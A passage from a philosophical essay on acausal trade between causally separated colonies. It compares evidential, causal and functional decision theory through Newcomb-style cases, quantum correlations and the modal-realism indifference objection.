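Defenders also point out that a cheat in an ordinary trade can wait for the other side to deliver before breaking the deal. A separated colony never sees the other comply, so it cannot cheat this way. Under relativity, events that light cannot connect have no absolute order, so there may be no fact about which colony acted first.

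This deals with the cheat who waits to see what the other side does. A colony might also cheat without waiting, because it thinks the other's act won't vary with its own last-minute change of mind. Whether this works depends on what the other's act is correlated with. On the earlier figures, the other colony gives with probability 0.9 if this one gives and 0.2 if it keeps. But if the other's act tracks what this colony resolves to do, and not what it finally does, then a colony that has resolved to give should expect the other to give with probability 0.9 whether it then gives or keeps. Keeping is worth 2.7 and giving only 1.7, so even an evidential reasoner would cheat.

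Let *t* be the probability that the other's act tracks this colony's final act, with a probability of 1 − t that it tracks only the resolution. If the colony resolves to give and does so, the other gives with probability 0.9 as before. If it resolves to give and then keeps, the probability is

q = 0.2t + 0.9(1 − t) = 0.9 − 0.7t

The gap between the two probabilities is 0.7*t*, and an evidential reasoner gives only if the gap is greater than 1/3, so *t* has to be greater than 10/21, or about 0.48. With these figures, the partner's act has to track the colony's final act nearly half the time, but the partner doesn't have to anticipate every change of mind.

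A causal reasoner would cheat whatever *t* is, so the reply to the cheating objection won't persuade anyone who already accepts the charge of irrationality. The reply assumes that the other colony's giving can count in favour of one's own giving even though neither causes the other.

### Coincidence, coordination or trade

Some critics say that trade is essentially a causal quid pro quo, in which one party's act causes the other to reciprocate and neither would have acted otherwise. They agree that trade usually involves agreement and verification but doesn't require them. They accept conditionality but add that it must be causal. Some causal route does connect the parties in every familiar trade, as the phone call connects the record collectors. But every familiar trade has also taken place on or near the Earth, and nobody concludes that trade is impossible elsewhere. The critics need a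 reason to think that the causal route is essential, which premises 2 and 3 are supposed to provide.

Others think that what looks like acausal trade is only coincidence. In a large enough multiverse, some agent will do X in the hope that someone does Y, and another will do Y in the hope that someone does X. Each gets what it wanted, but only because a multiverse that large was bound to contain both agents.

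This is a good objection to finding the pairs afterwards and calling them trades. It doesn't apply to twins, or to colonies with the same upbringing, because there one party's act is evidence of what the other does. But correlation alone isn't enough for trade. Reichenbach's leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, but they aren't trading illnesses. Even a perfect match isn't enough, since two stones with "give" painted on them match perfectly without trading.

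One suggestion is that the stones lack any model of the alternatives. On this view, two agents coordinate acausally only if each accurately considers what the other would do if its own choice were different, and this affects what it chooses. This condition excludes the stones, the actors, and two generous colonies that would give no matter what.

Much depends here on the word "accurately". Suppose each colony gives because it believes that the other's giving depends on its own, and both are wrong. Then each has made a mistake that happened to benefit the other, and the charge of coincidence is correct. To answer it, defenders have to show that the belief can be true of parties that cannot affect each other.

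Some defenders give up the word "trade" and speak of coordination. Agents in different places could each carry out their part of a shared policy, just as a person who sets an alarm at night and gets up when it rings carries out one plan at two times. If the agents want different things, they could each adopt the same contract, a procedure that each lets guide part of its behavior, as laws and social norms guide many people at once. Agents that cannot communicate would have to arrive at the same contract by reasoning. Some writers use "acausal trade" only where there is reciprocity, and "evidential cooperation in large worlds" where there is only correlation.

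Calling acausal trade "coordination" answers the charge that the term contradicts itself, but it doesn't remove the need for conditionality. Each colony still has to decide whether to adopt the contract, and following the contract means giving. A colony therefore has a reason to adopt it only if its choice is connected to the other colony's in a way that it may take into account.

Defenders also argue that ordinary trade already depends on prediction. Someone who puts a coin in a vending machine predicts that it will give her a drink, and the owner installed it because he predicted that people would buy from it. Pablo and colleagues reworded their definition in 2021 because parties to a causal trade can also predict each other well. *Acausal Trade* goes further and claims that one can analyse ordinary trade by asking which decision-making algorithm would do best on average across all the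 situations an agent might face, including those where others have made threats or promises. On this view, ordinary trade is acausal trade in which the parties may also communicate.

All trade involves prediction, but it doesn't follow that prediction is enough without causation. The buyer at the vending machine predicts an effect of her own act, since the coin makes the machine release the drink. The owner's prediction is closer to the acausal case, because he installed the machine before she arrived. But she doesn't buy a drink so that he will have installed it, and if she walks away, the machine will still be there. The example therefore gives the critic some support too, because it shows that one person can act on a prediction about another without giving the other any reason to fulfil it.

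A related proposal is to replace the distinction between causal and acausal trade with one between interaction-based and information-based trade. In an interaction-based trade, the parties interact at the start to learn what each other wants, and at the end to check that the other has delivered. In an information-based trade, they rely on evidence about each other in place of one or both of these interactions. For example, suppose a friend you trust tells you that if you put an apple in a certain machine, it will send $50 to a charity you like. You cannot check that it will, but giving up the apple seems worthwhile.

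The proposal extends this to more distant partners. Suppose a historian finds that an ancient civilisation cared about having apples in particular places and paid for them with donations to charity. She thinks its descendants may still do the same, so she puts an apple in one of those places. On this view, a partner's remoteness only weakens the evidence, and a trader can allow for that by offering less, as she would with any unreliable supplier.

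The apple example doesn't sever causal contact, because the apple can still affect the descendants. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that they find it and donate $50, and no chance that they donate if it isn't there. Then the apple raises the charity's expected donations by $15, entirely through ordinary causation. If the descendants are instead in another universe, they cannot see the apple, and they donate if they think that the historian probably put one out. If there is a 0.3 chance that they think so whatever she does, the charity can expect $15 with or without the apple, so she has no reason to put one out.

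She has a reason to put the apple out only if what the descendants think she will do depends somehow on what she does. Better information about them doesn't guarantee this. She could be certain that they exist, care about apples and always keep their word, and still expect the same donation whether or not she puts the apple out. So the distinction between interaction and information helps answer the worry that separated parties know too little about each other, but it doesn't answer the original argument.

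Some defenders of information-based trade answer that we can trade if and only if you will do your part if I do mine and won't if I don't, whether or not anyone calls the relation between us causal. But they then accept conditionality, and so premise 1 as read above, which means they have to reject premise 2 or premise 3.

An evidential reasoner rejects premise 2, because they count correlation as dependence even when neither of us influences the other. Functional decision theory suggests rejecting premise 3 instead. If the same computation determines both acts, an agent that settles its result may influence the other's act non-causally. The critic will reply that correlation makes my giving only a good sign that the other will give, and that the supposed non-causal influence is just correlation too.

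## Whether one choice can depend on another without causing it

Critics and defenders of acausal trade agree that the colonies' acts may be correlated. They disagree about whether, after separation, one colony's act can still depend on the other's in a way that gives a colony a reason to act.

### What happens if someone intervenes

We can test whether one thing causes another by changing the first from outside and seeing whether the second changes too. This change, called an intervention, has to come from outside so that a common cause doesn't change both. In Reichenbach's theatre troupe, learning that the leading man is ill raises the chance that the leading lady is ill from 17 to 43 per cent. But if a rival makes him ill by drugging him, her chance of being ill stays at 17 per cent, because the drug is no evidence about the food at the restaurant where they both eat.

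The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference by writing do(X) when someone sets X from outside. Take the two colonies whose founders may or may not have taught their settlers to respect distant strangers' values. If neither colony knows which upbringing it had, then

P(other gives | this one gives) = 0.82, and P(other gives | this one keeps) = 0.18

P(other gives | do(this one gives)) = P(other gives | do(this one keeps)) = 0.5

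The first line shows what an observer should expect of the other colony after learning what this colony did. The second shows what to expect if a mechanical fault released or locked up this colony's resources, whatever the settlers had decided. The fault is not evidence about anybody's upbringing, so the other colony is as likely to give as not.

No intervention on one colony will ever change anything in the other, however closely the two are correlated, and this is a strong point for the critics. Even with exact twins, if a cosmic ray switches one twin's choice from cooperating to defecting, the other still cooperates.

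Causal decision theory uses this test to evaluate choices. Gibbard and Harper assess each act with conditionals of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst explains that these conditionals are meant to track how effectively the act brings about the result, but argues that they sometimes fail to.

A settler might say, "If we were to give, that would be because our founders taught us respect, so the other colony would give too." Philosophers call this a backtracking conditional, because the settler reasons from the act back to its causes and then forward to the other colony's choice. Causal decision theorists exclude backtracking and hold fixed everything the act doesn't affect, including what the other colony does.

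Lewis defended the same restriction in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He complained that the non-causal theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters over which the agent has no control. Someone who leaves her bank statements unopened avoids bad news without reducing her debt. On Lewis's view, a colony that gives to get evidence of the other's generosity makes a similar mistake.

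### When good news is enough

An evidential reasoner can accept all this and still give. On this view, a colony can have reason to give without influencing its partner, as long as *p*, the chance that the partner gives if the colony gives, is sufficiently higher than *q*, the chance that the partner gives if the colony keeps.

The standard test of this view is the smoking lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

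Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion, and so do 20 per cent of non-smokers. Then 79.4 per cent of smokers get the cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent of non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking is worth $207,000 and refraining is worth $794,000, so EDT apparently recommends refraining. But refraining doesn't prevent the cancer, and the agent is $1,000 better off if she smokes, whether or not she has the lesion.

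Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle" defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells. The lesion can affect a deliberate choice only by affecting what the agent wants, and she can notice what she wants before she chooses. Suppose she feels a craving, and 80 per cent of people with that craving have the lesion. Her chance of cancer is already 79.4 per cent. If she smokes, she learns nothing more about whether she has the lesion, so she should smoke according to EDT.

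The same defence can also remove the reason for acausal trade. A colony that feels a strong pull toward generosity is in much the same position as one that knows how its founders raised it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following a version of EDT that relies on this defence smokes, but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The tickle defence removes only correlations that come from motives an agent can notice before deciding. Correlations that come from a shared way of deliberating remain, because an agent can know its motives without knowing what it will decide.

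How often cases like the smoking lesion arise is also disputed. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) credits Arif Ahmed and Huw Price with a convincing argument that such medical cases would have to be highly unusual. But self-knowledge doesn't help in XOR blackmail, another case from Yudkowsky and Soares. A homeowner has heard a rumor that termites are doing $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains that he sends this letter only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay.

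The probability that she has termites is 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses, and this remains true however well she understands herself. So under EDT, she should pay.

But paying doesn't keep termites away. Suppose half of all houses have them. Homeowners who would pay get the letter only when they don't have termites, and then lose $1,000. Their average loss is $500,500. Those who would refuse get the letter only when they have termites, and their average loss is $500,000. A gap between *p* and *q* therefore doesn't show that people who act on it do better.

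Ignoring correlations can be expensive too. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses 25 cents on average. A causal reasoner buys one anyway, because at least one box must seem to him worth $1.50 or more. The same reasoning would lead him to turn down the envelope in Spencer's case.

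He also knows he will do this. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, the buyer pays, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller only needs to predict him slightly better than chance to profit from a scheme like this.

This is an awkward result for CDT, but it doesn't show that the colonies should give. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, distinguishes between news that things are good in ways the agent can't control and news that the act itself makes things better. Gallow thinks that only the second counts in favor of the act. Buying a box is a sign that the purchase was bad, so a causal reasoner might learn to take that news seriously. When a colony gives, by contrast, the good news concerns only what its partner has done, and giving still leaves it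 1 unit worse off. A reasoner who accepted Gallow's distinction could admit that the buyer makes a mistake and still keep.

### Entangled particles

Experiments have repeatedly confirmed correlations between separated events that no ordinary common cause can explain. The CHSH game, named after the initials of four physicists, shows how strong these correlations are. Two players sit too far apart to exchange signals. A referee sends each player a random question, 0 or 1, and each answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case they win only if their answers differ.

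The players can agree on a plan beforehand, but no plan wins every time. Let *a₀* and *a₁* be the first player's planned answers to the two questions, and *b₀* and *b₁* the second player's. To win every time they would need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀, a₁ ≠ b₁

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. Any plan therefore fails for at least one of the four pairs of questions, so the players win at most 75 per cent of the time. Choosing a plan at random doesn't help, since no plan does better. But players who share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time by basing their answers on suitable measurements of those particles.

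Neither player can control the other's answer. With the best strategy, each player's answer is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever question the other player gets or measurement the other chooses. The correlation can be seen only when someone compares the two sets of answers.

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, used experiments of this sort to argue against CDT. They listed eight hypotheses about what is going on in such an experiment, and argued that three of them allow realistic decision problems in which CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics. They concluded that anyone who gives any of the three a probability above zero has strong reason to reject CDT. They conceded that the conflict doesn't arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation.

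Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, replied that these experiments are not Newcomb problems, and that CDT and EDT recommend the same acts in them. On their view, a causal decision theorist should take account of every lawlike correlation, possibly including acausal ones. That is a large concession for a defender of CDT, and it leaves open why a correlation guaranteed by the laws of physics should count when one guaranteed by arithmetic does not.

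Entanglement still doesn't let the colonies trade. Trade needs a connection between what one party chooses and what the other does, but entanglement connects two measurement results, which nobody chooses. Switching to a different measurement leaves the probability of each answer from the other player at 0.5, so *p* and *q* are equal. The colonies could agree before parting that each will give if its particle shows 0. But a colony that sees a 0 can expect the other to give whether or not it does so itself, just as if they had shared the result of a coin toss.

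### Dependence that is not causal

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a much simpler example of non-causal dependence in *Noncausal Connections* (1974). When Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. Her widowhood depended on his death, but no signal had to reach her, and she would have become a widow even if she had been in another galaxy. The dependence also runs in only one direction, since one could not kill Socrates by making Xanthippe a widow.

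If "influence" covers every kind of dependence, Kim's example shows that not all influence is causal. But a doctor examining Xanthippe when Socrates died would have found no change in her. She became a widow only because the word describes her relation to someone else. By contrast, when the second colony gives, its settlers leave trees standing that they would otherwise have cut down. A critic can therefore accept that descriptions of distant people depend on what happens here, and still deny that those people's conduct does.

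Functional decision theory (FDT) is the best-known attempt to apply non-causal dependence to choices. Yudkowsky and Soares start with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if their designs differ. The same holds if the second calculator is on the far side of the universe, where aliens might have discovered arithmetic independently of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence, meaning that both results depend on the same function, though neither causes the other.

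A predictor who models an agent works out what she will decide, and so does a twin who reasons as she does, so what they do can depend on her choice without being caused by it. A correlation alone isn't enough for this. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on a shared function. If someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The smoking lesion doesn't depend on the agent's choice either, because a lesion doesn't work out what she will decide.

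For the colonies, the procedure goes as follows.

1. The first colony treats the output of its decision procedure, for the problem it faces, as one variable, and its physical act as another.
2. It draws an arrow from the output to everything that depends on it. One arrow leads to its own act. If the second colony uses the same procedure on the same problem, another leads to the second colony's act.
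3. It sets the output to "give", works out what follows along the arrows and leaves everything else as it was. It then does the same for "keep".
4. It adopts whichever output gives the better result.

The functional calculation differs from the causal one only in where the colony intervenes. A causal reasoner intervenes on its physical act, which has no effect on the other colony, while a functional reasoner intervenes on the output of its decision procedure, on which both colonies' acts depend.

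Suppose the second colony uses the same procedure with probability *g*, and otherwise gives with a fixed probability *h*. Then

value of "give" = 3[g + (1 − g)h] − 1

value of "keep" = 3(1 − g)h

The difference is 3*g* − 1, so the colony gives if *g* is greater than 1/3. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to the probability of a shared procedure instead of the gap between *p* and *q*. If all the matching in the main example comes from a shared procedure, *g* is 0.7, so giving is worth 1.7 and keeping is worth 0.6, the same values as under EDT.

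EDT and FDT disagree when the correlation has another source. Suppose the founders merely instilled a habit in their settlers, as the lesion instils a craving. A colony that doesn't know its upbringing faces an evidential gap of 0.64, so EDT recommends giving. But *g* is zero, so FDT recommends keeping. FDT also recommends against paying in XOR blackmail, because the output of the homeowner's procedure doesn't affect whether she has termites.

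Yudkowsky and Soares offer a test that even a causal reasoner can use to tell these cases apart. If she had the chance before the predictor examined her, she would bind herself to take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill it. She would decline to bind herself not to smoke, because that would do nothing about the lesion. The test works because the predictor examines her later and can still respond to her commitment. Two colonies that were never in contact have no such earlier moment, so a shared procedure has to be distinguished from a shared habit in some other way.

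A critic can object that FDT intervenes on something nobody can change. A cosmic ray might make one calculator display 7337, but the other would still display 7336, and the sum itself would not change. If a decision is just an event in one place, like a number appearing on a display, it does not affect the other colony.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat deciding as the calculation, not the display of its result. The first colony's deliberation is its procedure running, so the colony doesn't learn the result first and then choose whether to follow it. If the other colony runs the same procedure, any considerations that lead the first to give will lead the other to give too.

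But a calculator doesn't make 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336 by adding them, and the critic can say that a deliberating colony likewise discovers what the procedure returns without determining it. Even if the procedure explains both acts, each act depends on the procedure, not on the other act. To establish conditionality, FDT's defenders must also identify a colony's choice with the output that both colonies share. Someone who thinks that a choice is a particular event, made by particular people at a particular time, has no reason to accept that.

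### If the procedure returned something else

Suppose the procedure returns "give". To compare the alternatives, the colony must also ask what would be true if the procedure returned "keep". But a fixed procedure with a fixed input can return only one output, so the colony has to reason from a mathematical impossibility, as if 6288 and 1048 added up to 7337.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge having no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula assumes the arrows are already known. Pearl showed how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has shown how to do this for subjunctive arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

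Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, considers the gap serious. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, anything would follow from supposing an output that the algorithm doesn't actually produce. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. All options would look equally good and equally bad.

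Schwarz also doubts that the colony's degrees of belief would still obey the laws of probability, because the colony would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out. And he asks whether the procedure's outputs in slightly different problems would stay the same if it returned "keep" in this one. If they wouldn't, the colony might give here because of what giving would achieve in those other problems.

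Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians already reason well about claims that may be impossible. For example, mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. FDT also needs only answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the procedure returned something else, not a general theory of impossible suppositions. People often answer such questions sensibly.

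The conjecture example supports FDT only in part. Mathematicians can explore what follows if a conjecture is true and what follows if it is false because they don't know which it is. A colony that hasn't finished deliberating can similarly treat "the procedure returns keep" as a live possibility and ask how probable the other colony's giving would then be. That question is sensible, but its answer is a conditional probability, which is what EDT uses. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that works this way, but say that nobody yet has a definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false statement of logic. There is still no account of the part of FDT that goes beyond EDT, its claim about what would be true if the procedure's output were different.

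Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, since there could be agents of that kind. This avoids the mathematical difficulty, but it wouldn't be enough for the colonies. If the first colony supposes that it is the kind that gives, it still needs a connection between being that kind and the second colony's giving. The connection can't be causal, and relying on a correlation would take the colony back to EDT.

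The case is harder when the partners are not exact copies. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) concede that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity as well as an account of logically impossible suppositions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill questions whether there is always a fact about which procedure something is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours would leave it out. It might compute the negative of each answer, or its makers might use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. Its physical workings are the same either way. If only the makers' conventions settle whether two calculators run the same procedure, it is unclear what could settle it for two colonies with no conventions in common. The *g* in the formula above might then have no definite value.

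Schwarz's best-known counterexample concerns how far this dependence extends. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would quite likely not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so under FDT he should have children. According to Schwarz, followers of FDT do much worse here than followers of CDT.

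Some of Schwarz's readers replied that the story undermines itself. The father's existence must have been at stake in the same way, as must the grandfather's, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children. That ancestor faced a different problem, so his choice needn't match. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only that the man has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle this without paradox. He asked to see FDT properly applied to the case. Neither side can show that the other has drawn the arrows wrongly, because there are no rules for drawing them.

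Schwarz sees changing what twins care about as a less exotic way to get them to cooperate. A causal reasoner who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. Likewise, if the first colony cared equally about both sets of values, it would lose 1 unit and gain 3 by giving, whatever the other colony did, so it would give for ordinary reasons. But this would be generosity rather than trade, because its giving would not be conditional on anything.

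One case from the discussion of Schwarz's essay troubled him more. A reader described an aircraft with three identical autopilots whose outputs go to a majority vote, and Schwarz replaced the autopilots with three pilots. They all have the same data, and each votes to continue or divert. Diverting is best if something has gone wrong with one of the pilots; otherwise they should continue.

A pilot's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree, which happens only if something has gone wrong, and then it is better to divert. A causal reasoner therefore votes to divert, since her vote does no harm in any other case. If all three reason this way, every flight diverts for no reason. EDT recommends voting to continue, which seems plainly right. Schwarz called the result perplexing at first glance and said this Newcomb-type problem would be relatively easy to set up.

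The pilots are all in causal contact with the aircraft, so this isn't acausal trade. But none of them affects how the others vote, and it seems wrong for each to deliberate as if the others' reasoning were unrelated to her own. The case makes it harder to dismiss correlated choices as a philosophical curiosity. It doesn't decide between EDT and FDT, because the pilots' votes are good evidence of one another and also come from similar reasoning.

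### Whether this amounts to control

Some opponents of CDT say that a person can control what her distant copy does. Imagine two copies of a deterministic program, light years apart, that receive the same inputs. Each has a whiteboard and a pen. If one copy wants any particular sentence to appear on the other's board, it can write that sentence on its own board and, barring a malfunction, the other copy will write it too. It would fail to make the boards differ even if someone offered it ten million dollars to do so.

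Suppose each copy can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. The only possible results are that both get a million or both get a thousand. A causal reasoner also considers the cases in which the copies choose differently, but the defender of control objects that those cases aren't available.

This control doesn't change anything, just as Hofstadter's player doesn't alter what is in the envelopes. The defender claims only that the copy's choice settles what is written on the other board, much as a choice in a deterministic world settles the future without changing it from one thing to another. The control also sends no information, because a copy that reads "hello from your twin" on its board wrote those words itself and learns nothing from them. So the example doesn't conflict with the rule that nothing travels faster than light.

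The control that two copies have over each other differs from ordinary control, which runs one way, as when a driver controls her car. Each copy controls the other to exactly the same extent. One could also say that neither controls the other and that both carry out the same program. This description fits the physical facts just as well, and it doesn't suggest that one copy's choice causes the other's.

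The example does give the defender a good reason not to hold the other copy's choice fixed. If a copy works out what it will get by cooperating while assuming that the other might defect, it is considering a situation it can't be in. That reason weakens as the copies become less alike. If one wears a red hat and the other a blue one, the boards may differ, though the copies might still make the same choice about the money. Two colonies with different histories and values are much less alike than two copies with different hats.

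Arif Ahmed devised a choice between two bets that raises the same issue without a second agent. A slip of paper says that the past state of the world was one that would cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the slip is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if the slip is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays more in either case, and nobody can affect the past, so CDT apparently recommends it. But in a deterministic world, anyone who takes Bet 1 shows the slip to be false and loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

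In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT, that examples like Ahmed's support EDT, and that a new theory has to get both kinds of case right. Kment proposes judging an option by what happens in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. This seems to keep the partner's act fixed in the case of the colonies. So one can accept Ahmed's verdict about the bet without accepting that the colonies should give.

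Wolfgang Spohn kept CDT but rejected its usual advice to take both boxes. *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) is subtitled "Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box", and Oesterheld and Conitzer count Spohn's theory among the one-boxing theories. Spohn includes the agent's decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions, in the causal model as a cause of her act. In Newcomb's problem, that situation can also cause the prediction, because the predictor bases the forecast on what the agent is like. An agent who evaluates the whole situation, and not just the final movement of her hand, therefore has a causal reason to take one box.

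Spohn's model works in Newcomb's problem because a causal path leads from the agent's state of mind to the box. No such path leads from the first colony's state of mind to the second colony, so the model does not by itself give causal reasoners a way to cooperate with twins, even if, as Lewis argues, a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. An earlier cause may have shaped both colonies, but neither can now decide what that cause was. To support trade between them, Spohn's approach would have to treat their two decision situations as one, and FDT still lacks an account of how to do that.

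## Whether a fixed multiverse leaves anything to decide

Some critics argue that if deterministic laws settle everything that happens in every universe, no choice can make the multiverse better or worse. Acausal trade across a multiverse would then fail whether or not the parties' choices depend on each other.

The many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics is the usual setting for this objection. Its laws settle which branches there are, what happens in each, and how large a share of the whole each branch has. (In the earlier notation, the shares are |α|² and |β|², and they add up to 1.) Suppose that someone cares about what happens in every branch. The total of what she values is

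T = Σ_b m_b × v_b

where m_b is the share of branch *b*, and v_b is how good things are there by her values. Physics fixes every term, so T is a constant. If she wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, the number across the multiverse is already settled. When two agents cooperate in one pair of branches, they do not shrink the branches in which similar agents fail to cooperate.

The critics conclude that all her options have the same expected value, so she has no reason to prefer any of them. On their view, an agent can't have reasons unless it cares only about its own branch, where events vary with what it does. Such an agent wouldn't care about a forest in another branch, so it would gain nothing by trading for one.

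This argument seems to prove too much. If fixed shares make it pointless to help someone in another branch, they also make it pointless to pick up a cup, because the branches in which she picks it up and those in which she doesn't are equally fixed. Caring only about her own branch doesn't avoid the problem, since the same laws settle what happens there. The critics may answer that she doesn't yet know what will happen in her own branch, but this doesn't set it apart, because she doesn't know the total for the multiverse either.

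Critics can also point out that an agent's hand can move a cup, while nothing she does moves anything in another branch. That difference is real, but it doesn't depend on the multiverse being fixed, because it would also exist in a multiverse governed by chance. So the critics have returned to the claim that only causal influence gives an agent a reason to act.

### Comparing whole multiverses

Although T is fixed, its expected value can still depend on what she does, because she doesn't know which candidate multiverse is real and her act is evidence about which one is. Defenders of acausal trade therefore say she should compare complete candidate multiverses, each with its own branches and shares, rather than branches within a single multiverse.

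The two colonies have four candidates to consider. Suppose the first colony initially thinks it is as likely to give as to keep, and that *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2 as before.

| Candidate | Credence before deciding | Sum of both colonies' payoffs | First colony's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 0.45 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the first gives | 0.05 | 2 | −1 |
| Only the second gives | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
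| Both keep | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The true sum is 4, 2 or 0, and it never changes. Before the first colony decides, its expected value is 2.1. If the colony gives, it can rule out the two candidates in which it keeps, and the expected sum becomes

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8

If it keeps, the expected sum is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4

When someone is uncertain about a fixed quantity, its expected value can depend on the evidence she has. The number of aces in a hand is fixed once the cards are dealt, but a player who turns over an ace should still raise her estimate of that number.

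These sums don't yet give the first colony a reason to trade, because they include payoffs it doesn't care about. A colony that wanted to maximize the sum would give without a trade, since its gift adds 2 whatever the other colony does. The two expected sums differ by 3.4, of which 2 comes from the gift itself and only 1.4 from what the gift indicates about the other colony. By the first colony's own values, the expected totals are still 1.7 if it gives and 0.6 if it keeps. The gift itself lowers its expected total by 1, and the evidence that the other colony gives raises it by 2.1.

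Some defenders make the bolder claim that the agent is an abstract computation that acts through people in each world and determines which multiverse is real. This claim resembles functional decision theory and has the same difficulty with reasoning from impossible suppositions. Defenders don't need this claim to answer the objection that the total is fixed, because the agent's uncertainty about the total is enough.

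### Why a causal reasoner still keeps

A causal reasoner can accept that 3.8 and 0.4 are the right estimates for someone who learns what the colony did, but she is asking what would happen if the colony gave. On Lewis's theory, the answer depends on which of the possible worlds where the colony gives are most similar to the actual one. In *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, Hill (2022) sets out Lewis's priorities for judging similarity. The first is to avoid large and widespread violations of physical law, the second is to match the actual facts over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid even small, local violations.

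Suppose the colony in fact keeps. To imagine it giving, we keep history the same until shortly before the choice, then allow a tiny violation of the laws of nature, perhaps in one settler's brain. The other colony is too far away to be affected, so it still does what it actually did. Giving therefore leaves the first colony 1 unit worse off than keeping.

Defenders of acausal trade object that in a deterministic universe, a different choice would require a different past. They argue that imagining a change in one's own act while holding everything else fixed treats the act as a second uncaused event, alongside the Big Bang.

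But the causal reasoner doesn't believe that her act is uncaused. She imagines the small violation only to avoid backtracking. Knowing that the multiverse is fixed doesn't settle whether she is right to avoid it, which is the question Newcomb's problem raises.

### Moral indifference and other possible worlds

Philosophers have debated a similar objection to modal realism since the 1970s. Modal realism is David Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as ours and that no world can affect another. Robert Adams asked in 1974 what could be wrong with bringing about an evil if it will occur in some other world anyway.

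A forum post by sordavie (2004), in *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. We try to act well because we want there to be as little evil as possible.
2. If modal realism is true, every possible evil occurs in some world.
3. So nothing we do changes the total amount of evil.
4. So we should not care how we act.

Lewis (1986) answered this in a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds* called "A Road to Indifference?". He denied that our ordinary wants concern the total across all worlds. Someone who wants to live wants to survive herself, and would not be satisfied to learn that a person like her survives in another world. He also thought it futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because it could not have been. He accepted that there was a problem for utilitarians who want to maximize the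 total good wherever it occurs and whoever receives it.

Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, finds this answer convincing for self-interest. A person who buys a lottery ticket knows that someone will win, but wants to win herself. The answer seems less convincing for morality. When discussing poverty in distant countries, people sometimes say that we are responsible only for our own people, and others reject that view on moral grounds.

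sordavie raises another difficulty. On Lewis's theory, what I would cause depends on what happens in similar worlds. So a person who doesn't want to cause evil seems to be concerned about other worlds after all. However, a sailor may consult the stars to find her position without caring what happens to them. Other worlds can similarly help determine what my act would cause without being what I care about.

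Lewis's answer removes the motive for acausal trade only with worlds that have no spatial or temporal connection to ours. A colony that cares only about its own world gains nothing from a forest in another, but Lewis treats everything connected to us in space and time as part of our world. Two colonies separated by an event horizon therefore share a world, and so, arguably, do quantum branches with a common past. A colony could accept Lewis's answer and still value a forest beyond its horizon.

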